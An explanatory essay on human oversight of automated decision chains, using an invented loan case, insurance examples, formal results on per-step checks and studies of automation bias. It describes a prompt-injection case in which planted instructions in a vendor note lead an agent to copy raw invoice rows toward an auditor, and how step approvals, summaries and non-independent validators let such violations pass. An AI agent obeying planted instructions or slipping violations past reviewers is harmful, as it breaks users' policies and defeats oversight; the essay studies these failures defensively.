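# Human oversight of decisions made through many small automated steps

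## Automated chains and human approval

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people watch, approve, correct or stop what a computer system does. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions use personal data, sets a fairly demanding standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

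Much automated work now runs as a chain (also called a pipeline), a series of steps in which each step works on what earlier steps produced. A common safeguard is step approval, in which a person approves or rejects one action or intermediate result before the chain continues. Sometimes the steps add up to a consequential decision, one that seriously affects someone's health, money, rights or life, or that is hard to reverse. (The law has its own tests for what counts as a decision.) A person who approves every step may not control the result.

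### A loan application in six steps

In an invented case, a woman applies for a home loan. She earns €24,000 a year in a school kitchen and another €12,000 on a ferry every summer, and she has done both jobs for six years. Repayments would be €9,600 a year. The lender runs her application through six automated steps, and a clerk approves each one.

| Step | What the system produces | What the clerk confirms |
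|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect documents | Payslips, tax returns, bank statements | Nothing is missing |
| 2. Extract income | €24,000 from the school, €12,000 from the ferry company | The figures match the payslips |
| 3. Classify the type of employment | School job "permanent", ferry job "irregular" | The labels are on the lender's list and fit the jobs |
| 4. Check for fraud | No warning | The report is clean |
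| 5. Compute a score | A score below the cut-off | The arithmetic is correct |
| 6. Draft the letter | A refusal | The letter matches the score |

The lender's list has no label for seasonal work, so "irregular" is a fair choice for a job that stops every September. But the score formula counts only half of irregular income, a precaution meant for casual workers. This reduces her counted income from €36,000 to €30,000. Repayments that would have taken under 27% of her income now take 32%, which exceeds the lender's 30% limit, so the chain ends in a refusal. Each of the clerk's six approvals correctly answered the question on the screen, but the clerk was never asked whether she could repay the loan.

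Lenders already automate work of this kind. According to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026), a trade press report, AI agents are moving deeper into the mortgage process. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out a task using tools such as files, email or a browser. The software maker Vesta, which sells these agents, advertises in *AI agents for loan operations* that lenders use them to verify employment, review credit and make initial underwriting decisions. Neither source shows that any real lender has the fault in the example.

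Suppose the lender also has a policy of counting in full any income that has recurred for three years. The refusal breaches that policy, but the clerk cannot see the breach in the letter or the label alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed step to earlier ones. A local violation, such as another applicant's name on the letter, is visible in the proposed step itself. The paper is about agents that ask permission to send files and messages, where the approval prompt shows only the next step, and the clerk's six screens have the same limitation.

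### Three separate failures

Nobody in the example judges the application as a whole, so the lender has no outcome review, in which a person judges the combined result with the evidence and the authority to change it. Adding more step approvals would not create one. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise reason from the theory of computation. It treats a human-machine process as a program that at certain points passes a question to a person and continues with the answer. The question is a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, and a bare halt does not count as an output. By that test, a clerk with a yes/no button never answers a real query, because the clerk can stop the application but the only letter the chain can produce is the refusal.

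Chiodo and colleagues call this arrangement trivial monitoring. In endpoint action, the person answers one real question at the end, such as whether to grant the loan, refuse it or offer a smaller one. In involved interaction, the person can step in repeatedly, for example by changing the label at step three, asking for more payslips and running the later steps again.

Splitting a decision into steps can still make sense. Chiodo and colleagues point out that answering twenty yes/no questions is much easier for a person than choosing among the million or so combinations of answers. Questions along the way also expose parts of a process that would otherwise stay opaque. Chiodo and colleagues also regard the power to halt as a crucial safety role, but a person who can only halt the chain cannot change a wrong refusal to an approval.

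The lender could add a senior officer who must sign every refusal. The officer's screen shows a counted income of €30,000, a repayment share of 32% and a recommendation to refuse. Refusal is right on those figures. The screen does not show the missing €6,000, because step five passed on a total without its history. The officer reviews the outcome in name, but sees only what earlier steps passed on. The EDPS describes this as a general feature of such systems, in which the output on the reviewer's screen often reflects a series of intermediate steps and decisions that the system has already made. Automation bias makes the officer less likely to look for the history, because it is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, instead of checking for oneself.

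Formally, the officer is using decision support, software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person who decides. Decision-support drift occurs when officers gradually come to sign whatever arrives, so that the advice settles the decision while their formal role stays the same. The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 introduced an algorithm to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the algorithm's recommendation. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of drift, since officers would also often agree with an accurate tool. Distinguishing drift from justified agreement requires looking at cases where the tool was wrong.

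A reviewer who has the whole file may still lack the time or authority to use it. If the invented lender receives 200 applications a day, each needing six approvals, and the clerk spends twenty seconds on each approval, the approvals alone take six hours and forty minutes. An example of limited authority comes from Poland, where the public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The system also presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess, so a reviewer can lack both authority and evidence.

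Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The senior officer lacks the information, the Polish advisers lacked the agency, and the Robodebt targets pulled employees' intentions away from protecting claimants. The conditions fit the clerk less well because they describe an operator who already has a decision to oversee, and nobody gave the clerk the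 decision about the loan. A lender that hired more clerks or trained them better would still have no one whose job was to ask whether the applicant could repay.

### Before, during and after an action

People can oversee automated work before an action takes effect, while the work is under way, or afterwards. For example, a clerk might approve a letter before it goes out, a supervisor might watch applications move through the chain and halt it when refusals of seasonal workers jump, and an auditor might pull fifty refused files in September to check them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the usual terms for these: "in-the-loop" approval, "on-the-loop" monitoring and batch review.

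Authors use the names inconsistently. The EDPS uses "real-time" oversight to mean mainly a review before the output takes effect, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also puts confirmation prompts before high-impact actions under the real-time heading. Both would count as approval before the action in the terms used for the lender.

Oversight can begin even earlier. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who work with agents and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before handing over a task, drafting a plan with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing the output afterwards. For the lender, setting limits would include adding "seasonal" to the list of labels before any application arrives, which is probably the easiest way to prevent this refusal.

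A person's position in the approval chain affects what they can see and what they can still change. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one action, while an operator who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks for approval, they call the exchange "notification", because the person no longer controls anything.

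So a checkpoint has to come before the consequence that matters, which may be later or earlier than when the software asks for approval. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds two requirements for what follows the action: validation, with evidence sufficiently independent of the system that acted, and recovery, which means stopping, reversing, compensating for or repairing the result. Recovery is often partial. An engineer can restore files to an earlier version while a message that the agent sent remains public. The lender can withdraw its refusal, but by then another buyer may have the house, so the September audit would help next summer's applicants more than this one.

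### How agents differ from older decision support

Older systems mostly gave the reviewer a single output to check, such as a prediction or a risk score, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recount in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An agent takes many steps and chooses them as it goes. The lender's chain is a fixed workflow, in which staff wrote the six steps and knew in advance where the clerk's approval would come. An agent told to "process this application" might email the ferry company, run the fraud check twice or not at all, and write its own summary of the applicant's income. The lender couldn't set an approval point at step three in advance because it wouldn't know what that step would be.

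The number of steps also grows. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, each user instruction set off around ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. More of the available tools also let agents change things, while earlier tools mostly let them look things up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of 177,436 agent tools, reports that tools for modifying an environment rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over 16 months.

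Step approval scales badly under these conditions. With sixty actions per application instead of six, the hypothetical clerk would need almost 67 hours a day to approve them all, and the clerk's attention would fail well before that. This decline in attention as a person answers one approval request after another is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's coding agent asks by default before it runs commands or modifies files, and the company acknowledges the problem in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may be overwhelmed long before any specific failure comes to light.

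The *Singapore Consensus* proposes placing human decisions at defined points in long chains, according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, instead of having people approve every action. This is sensible for an action that is dangerous in itself, such as deleting a database, but it helps less with the loan. A lender that chose its approval points by the risk of each action would require approval for the letter but not for the label, since a label in a database looks harmless.

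*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in overseeing agents that take many small actions, where the stakes of each may be low but the combined consequences can be severe. There is little point in delegating the work if a person reviews every action, but if they review only overall patterns, the harm may be noticed too late. The paper proposes that people put much of their effort into setting rules before the agent starts and inspecting the work after it finishes, with agreed conditions for calling a person in during the work. This depends on somebody foreseeing which conditions matter, and the lender's staff did not foresee the ferry.

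### What each kind of evidence can show

Zhu and Cai judge evidence by the particular claim it has to support. This approach suits the subject because its four kinds of evidence have different limits. Theory can show the conditions under which correct approvals may add up to a wrong outcome, but not how often this happens. Experiments can measure the catch rate, the share of truly wrong or harmful items that a reviewer stops, because the experimenters planted the errors. However, Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. Usage records cover real work at scale but seldom show whether an approval was right. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the researchers could examine the actions of customers' agents only one at a time and could not see any human review downstream. Documented cases can establish that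 a chain harmed someone, and sometimes exactly how, but they give no failure rate because investigators usually open a case when something has gone wrong.

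## Why approved steps may not add up to an approved outcome

The clerk in the loan example gave six correct approvals, but the applicant still received a refusal that broke the lender's policy. Four mechanisms can produce results like this. A rule may apply only to the chain as a whole, judgments on the parts may contradict the judgment on the whole, small error rates may accumulate, and early steps may discard information a later reviewer would need. Approving each step more carefully reduces the accumulation of errors but does little about the other three. Theory also shows when checking every step is enough, which is the case for many real rules.

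### Rules about the whole chain

Hossain and colleagues explain cumulative violations with the case of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Approving the request would complete the violation by sending the auditor the raw rows, but nothing in the request shows that the file contains them.

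In their formal account, a monitor records every event in the chain: the operation, its actual arguments, the resources involved and the observed effects. After each event e the monitor updates a running state, S(t) = F(S(t−1), e(t)), which includes a map of where every file came from. The map follows a lineage rule. When a step writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of all its inputs:

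L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The raw invoice rows remain in report.csv's ancestry, however often the agent copies or reformats the data. Before the next action, the monitor predicts the action's effect, given the state. It then returns "unknown" if the lineage record is incomplete, "violation" if the record is complete and the effect breaks the user's policy, and "allowed" otherwise. The monitor checks for missing evidence first, so it never treats a gap in the record as a sign of safety.

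A stricter reviewer would not solve the problem. Two sequences of steps can end in the same request to send report.csv to the auditor, with the file holding totals in one case and raw rows in the other. A reviewer who sees only the request has to answer both the same way, and will either approve the forbidden transfer of raw rows or block the permitted transfer of totals. Here the reviewer could open the file to check, but after a longer chain of steps, the contents may no longer show where they came from.

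The lineage rule is cautious, so on its own it would flag some legitimate files. A file of totals, for example, also descends from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to check whether the agent added the rows up or copied them, and compare that with the user's restriction. Hossain and colleagues add that their definitions give no guarantee for unfamiliar tools, unobserved side effects or ambiguous policies.

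They tested the monitor at 80 scripted checkpoints where the next action would complete a cumulative violation. It flagged 69 of them (86.2%). Without the lineage map it flagged 48 (60.0%), and without any cumulative state only 16 (20.0%). The scripts are variants of 16 templates, so the percentages may not carry over to real offices. The comparison is still informative, because the same program with the same policy missed four violations in five once it had to judge without the history. (The paper also tried the history out on human reviewers, as an approval screen.)

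Violations of this kind can happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that must refer any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years to a manager. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the check correctly finds them under the limit and the account is processed automatically. A later document adds a valid claim of $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000. But the check has already run, and the insurer quotes a price without referring the account to a manager.

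The obvious fix is to run the check last, just before the quote goes out. Kurady and colleagues point out that this check would have to collect totals from several steps and apply each step's rules, so it would already be a review of the whole chain. They also argue that when a chain has several such limits, on figures that settle at different steps, no single position is late enough to check them all. That seems too strong, since every figure is final by the time the quote goes out.

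In another of their cases, moving the check would not help. The insurer must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions to its guidelines, and the software finds four. One step then removes an exception by correcting an address, another by deleting an earlier loss as a duplicate, and a third by classing a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. The escalation check therefore receives a count of one. Any of these changes alone would have left three exceptions, enough to trigger escalation, so an auditor who examined the steps one at a time would have no reason to object to any of them. Whichever change runs second takes the count below the limit. The insurance cases are constructed illustrations, and how often real insurers have this problem remains an open question.

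### Majorities for the parts and against the whole

Suppose a bank lends only if the applicant's income is reliable and the house is worth enough to secure the loan. Three reviewers study the same complete file.

| Reviewer | Is the income reliable? | Is the house worth enough? | Grant the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

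Each reviewer is consistent and has all the evidence. Yet a majority finds each condition met and a majority rejects the loan, because the two conditions have different majorities and only Ana belongs to both. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid and two may find that the defendant's behaviour breached it, while only one finds the defendant liable.

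A chain that takes a vote at each step and then combines the results will grant this loan. The same can happen without voting if the bank gives the income check to Ben and the valuation to Carla, because both approve their step although each would have refused the loan. With three conditions, a majority can accept each condition even though everyone opposes the outcome. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, which they would do if the danger is serious, the device effective and the sacrifice bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition gets two votes out of three, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

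The problem is not limited to majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet three modest-looking requirements and always produce group judgments that are complete, consistent and include whatever they logically imply. The procedure must accept any combination of rational individual judgments, treat all people alike, and give the same result for the same pattern of votes, whatever the proposition.

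Groups therefore have to give something up. They can hand the decision to one person. They can require a supermajority, which for three propositions (the two conditions and the loan) means more than two thirds, but then the reviewers in the table could not decide any of the three. Or they can vote only on the conditions and let those results determine the conclusion.

Step approval amounts to voting only on the conditions, which has some merit. Suppose each of the three reviewers judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. They would grant a sound loan 80% of the time if they voted on the conditions, but only 70% of the time if they voted on the loan itself. But voting on the conditions would also make them slightly more likely to grant a loan that fails one condition (9% against 7%).

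So the dilemma undermines the inference from "our staff approved every part" to "our staff approved the decision", but it doesn't prove that the chain reached the wrong answer about the loan in the table. Its scope is also fairly narrow, because it cannot arise when a single consistent clerk answers every question.

### Errors that accumulate

In the cases so far, every step worked correctly. Real steps sometimes go wrong, and a long chain has many chances for an error. If a chain has n steps, each goes wrong independently with probability p, and a reviewer catches and corrects a share c of the errors, then the share of cases that still contain an error is 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ. Some invented rates illustrate how this share changes.

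| Chain | Cases with an error, no reviewer | Cases with an error, reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps, 5% error rate at each | 26.5% | 14.1% |
| 30 steps, 2% error rate at each | 45.5% | 26.0% |

Although each step in the longer chain is more than twice as reliable, the longer chain with a reviewer does about as badly as the shorter chain without one. The reviewer would have to catch about three quarters of the errors to bring the thirty-step chain down to 14.1%.

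An error counted in these figures may not lead to a wrong decision. A misspelled street name, for example, may change nothing. The figures also assume that errors at different steps are independent, which can overstate the share of cases containing an error. If the same 5% of files went wrong at all six steps, perhaps because of bad scans, only 5% of cases would contain an error instead of 26.5%.

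Assuming that a reviewer's checks are independent can overstate the chance of catching an error. If an error stays in the file through six checks and the reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing it each time, six independent checks would all miss it only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). But if all six rely on the same misleading summary, a reviewer who is misled once may be misled every time, and the miss rate can stay at 50%. Even partial dependence limits the benefit of repeated checks. If the summary leaves out the necessary evidence in 40% of cases, rereading it cannot bring the miss rate below 40%.

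Some evidence suggests that automated reviewers share errors in this way. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests Jev, a model that picks an answer in one pass without writing out any reasoning. The researchers gave Jev a log of updates with a one-line summary and asked for the final state. With a correct summary, Jev answered correctly in every condition. When the summary omitted the last update, Jev chose the outdated state in 61% to 100% of the questions that offered it, even though the log contradicted the summary. It made this error more often when the logs were longer.

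Open models of the same type showed the same pattern, so using one as a second checker would probably add little. A model that wrote out its reasoning first rejected 95% of the outdated summaries, which suggests a different kind of checker can help.

Kurady and colleagues argue that recounting a figure from the original records is sound only if whoever interprets the policy is independent of the step that went wrong. Two language models with similar tendencies may both class the same exception as immaterial. Public documentation seldom covers this independence. In an audit of 63 papers and other public documents about agents, *When Agents Act Unwatched* found clear descriptions of activity logs in 37 and of a validator's independence in only four. The paper also warns that the system that acted may generate both the explanation and the validation that justify its action, which would leave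 a reviewer relying on a single source.

### What later reviewers cannot recover

The senior officer in the loan example saw a counted income of €30,000 and nothing to show that €6,000 was missing. Summaries in words can lose information in a way that is harder to spot, because each one may be accurate.

Kurady and colleagues follow an insurance file containing five important facts, including an unverified sprinkler certificate and a large earlier loss "under investigation". Each step summarizes the previous step's output. The summaries first reduce the loss to a figure of $180,000, without the words "under investigation", and later omit it entirely. The underwriter receives only one of the five facts and accepts the account, although the full file supported a referral. Checking each summary would not have helped, because the checker could compare it only with the previous summary.

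*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 300 sections of quarterly reports from large American companies. Two language models judged each section bearish, neutral or bullish, then judged a one-pass summary about 4% as long. The verdict changed in 31.5% of cases. Rereading the full text changed it in only 7.0%, so most of the changes came from the summary. The readers were models, and human analysts might be easier or harder to mislead.

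Many of the lost facts were qualifications, such as caveats, comparisons and other facts that help readers interpret a headline figure. These made up 25% of the facts in the originals and 9% in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing qualifications back, 37% of the changed verdicts reverted to the original, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of routine or random facts. Most verdicts did not revert, so lost qualifications are probably only part of the explanation. Instructing the model to keep caveats and comparisons reduced the share of verdicts that changed from 31.5% to 21.2%.

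A chain of steps can also lose the information that nobody has checked a claim. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested this by passing notes about a request's authorization, marked as unverified, through a summarizer and a program that compresses memory. An automated approver then decided on the request. Approvers accepted almost no risky requests when the mark was intact, but after the notes had gone through the chain, they accepted between 57% and 81%, depending on the approver. The mark also led approvers to reject many safe requests. The chain changed the length and tone of the notes too, so the missing mark may not account for the whole rise.

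Early steps remove options as well as information. The lender's chain scored the loan the applicant had asked for, with repayments of €9,600 a year. A slightly smaller loan, with repayments of €9,000 a year, would have met the 30% limit even on her reduced income. No step checked for this, and the clerk at the end could only send the refusal or stop it.

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described a similar loss of options as the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts his example, the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The railway was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. It could not cover its costs and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters. Travellers had only been choosing how to make each trip, but their combined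 choices decided whether Ithaca would have a railway, though nobody had asked them about that. Kahn wrote that consumers can fall victim to "the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

The commuters' dismay is weak evidence that closing the line was a mistake, since they might have refused to pay what it cost to run. Kahn makes the more careful claim that if a hundred people each choose a small option, it doesn't follow that they would have voted for the large result. The clerk's six approvals are equally poor evidence of what the clerk would have decided about the loan. But the lender is in a better position than Ithaca was, because it can ask its one clerk about the loan before the letter goes out.

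### When a check at every step is enough

Applying the right test to every step can rule out some forbidden outcomes. Kurady and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the $100 limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. A check that added each price to the day's total and blocked any purchase that took it above $250 would stop the third purchase.

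This check works for any number of purchases. The total starts at zero, which is within the limit, and the check allows a purchase only if the new total would also be within the limit. The total therefore stays within the limit after every purchase, so nobody has to judge the day as a whole.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out when a check before each action can enforce a policy. First, every breach must occur at a definite point, after which nothing can undo it (computer scientists call such a policy a safety property). Second, the check must be able to tell, from the record so far and the proposed action, whether the action would reach that point. If both conditions hold, a check that blocks those actions and no others prevents every breach and never interferes with a permitted sequence. If either fails, no check can do both.

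Many ordinary rules qualify. *VIGIL* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on agents, names three common forms: an action may happen only after a particular safeguard, someone must meet an obligation before releasing a document, and certain data must never reach certain places. The restriction on the invoice rows has the third form, so a monitor with a lineage map can enforce it one action at a time.

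| Goal | What the check needs to know | Is a check at every step enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than $250 a day | The total so far | Yes |
| Send no raw invoice rows to the auditor | The ancestry of every file | Yes, if the record is complete |
| Refer accounts with large losses before quoting | All losses on file at the moment of the quote | Yes, if it runs at the quote |
| Pay only after confirmation | Whether confirmation has arrived | Yes |
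| Confirm every payment eventually | What will happen later | No |
| Treat applicants alike if they differ only in nationality | The answer in the other case | No |
| Lend only to people who can repay | A judgment on the whole file | Only if that judgment is right |

Ray uses a rule that payments must eventually be confirmed to show where such checks fail. If the check allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that someone would have confirmed a minute later. An organisation can sometimes avoid the problem by requiring confirmation before the payment.

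Equal treatment is harder to rewrite in this way because checking it means comparing two runs of a system. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for goals of this kind, a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no violations, since either run could be acceptable on its own. Overseers therefore have to compare cases, accept false alarms, or prevent unequal treatment by keeping the irrelevant fact from the system.

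The ability to repay is hard to check for a different reason, because a program can't simply look it up. Ray's example is a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, where a fallible judge has to decide whether a message contains any. The check then can't guarantee compliance, and missing fewer breaches means wrongly blocking more messages.

The lender's policy on recurring income is easier to enforce. Before any refusal goes out, a program could recalculate the applicant's income from the original payslips and tax returns. It would find €36,000 and stop the letter. This check runs at a single step but uses the whole file, so it could count as either a step check or an outcome review. It differs from the clerk's six screens, none of which showed how the lender had reached the figure it used.

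*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that most current systems for agents verify single actions and that none reliably ensures the safety of the whole task at scale. Writing the conditions is also difficult. The test policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and many exemptions, and the paper warns that policies of this size easily contain mistakes. Tether therefore asks a language model either to prove that no permitted sequence of actions can break a stated goal or to find a sequence that does. The proof works by induction, like the one for the spending limit, and is checked in the proof-checking language Lean. Such a proof covers only the goals that someone has written down.

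## Experiments on people taking a machine's advice

The senior officer in the loan example sees a recommendation to refuse and can sign or question it. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision for decades, usually by giving people some advice that is wrong and counting how often they follow it. These experiments measure how well a person checks a single recommendation, which step approval requires at a minimum.

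*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, predates most of the experiments. It discusses operators who supervise automatic systems and step in when something goes wrong. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, Bainbridge argues that operators lose skill and awareness as the system does more of the work, so they are least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how well people monitor such systems in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants did a simulated flight task, some with only the instruments and others with a computer that also watched the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the computer monitored less well than those without it, because they missed events it did not announce. They also followed its recommendations when accurate instruments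 showed that these were wrong.

An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when a clerk overlooks a forged payslip that the fraud check didn't flag. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, as when an officer signs a mistaken refusal despite having the payslips at hand.

People can make either error without being lazy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance in aviation, medicine and the military to how people divide their attention. Someone who trusts the machine watches it less, which is often sensible if the machine is usually right and there is other work to do.

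### Wrong advice about medical images

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) regards *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In that study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

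| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America. Experience helped, but even this group gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

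The study reports no readings made without suggestions, so the table does not compare AI with no AI. Correct suggestions may have raised the first column, and wrong ones may have lowered the second. Sánchez adds that no patient depended on the readings and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in clinical systems. The high error rate may not make the effect look too large, though, because frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious.

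Other studies did include an unaided comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnostic task with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% unaided to 39%. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The result still matters for step approval, because a reviewer who sees no warning has nothing in particular to check.

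Wrong advice from a person can have much the same effect as wrong advice from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy under either label. Replacing an automated step with a human one may therefore do little to help the reviewer who comes after it.

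*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found what appears to be a much smaller effect among pathologists. They judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led a pathologist to abandon a correct judgment. Time pressure did not change this rate but made the errors more severe.

However, the 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so it is a poor measure of how often experts gave way when they were right and the AI was wrong. The experts changed their minds to match the AI 67 times, and 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

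### Doctors advised by language models

Language models can produce fluent arguments for their recommendations, which might make wrong recommendations more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

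The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice had errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the sound recommendations did no harm, scores fell by about 28 points on the three flawed ones. About 70% of doctors in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

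As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken the course. The training did not prevent the effect, but the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group working without AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) compared doctors' answers before and after they saw a language model's advice. The 46 doctors, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions about skin conditions. They then saw the model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

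In 48 decisions the doctor had started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 31 of these (64.6%). The result depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported the model:

| Doctor's view of the sources | Doctor right, model wrong: kept the right answer | Doctor wrong, model right: switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
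| None supports the model | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |

The researchers did not assign doctors to see supportive or unsupportive sources. Some wrong answers may have been easier to find support for and harder to reject because they were more plausible. The percentages are also rough, since they come from only 48 decisions. Still, the study gives a reason for caution about chains that attach references to each result, because a reviewer may see a reference that seems to fit and become more confident in a wrong conclusion.

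### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it better than their own judgment. The right-hand column of the table shows possible examples. Doctors stuck to the wrong answer in 61 (36%) of the 171 decisions where they were wrong and the model was right. They gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where the model was wrong, so the two mistakes were about equally common per opportunity.

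The largest experiment described here, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants judged whether ten aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. It also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

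Participants who knew very little about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with some knowledge and experience, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. In their view, beginners distrust the machine, people with some background trust it too much, and the most knowledgeable trust it more appropriately.

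The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The researchers could randomize the advice but not people's backgrounds, and few participants were at the top of the scale (only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly). Changing an answer may also improve it. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than if they had guessed between friend and enemy. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice from a well-tested system.

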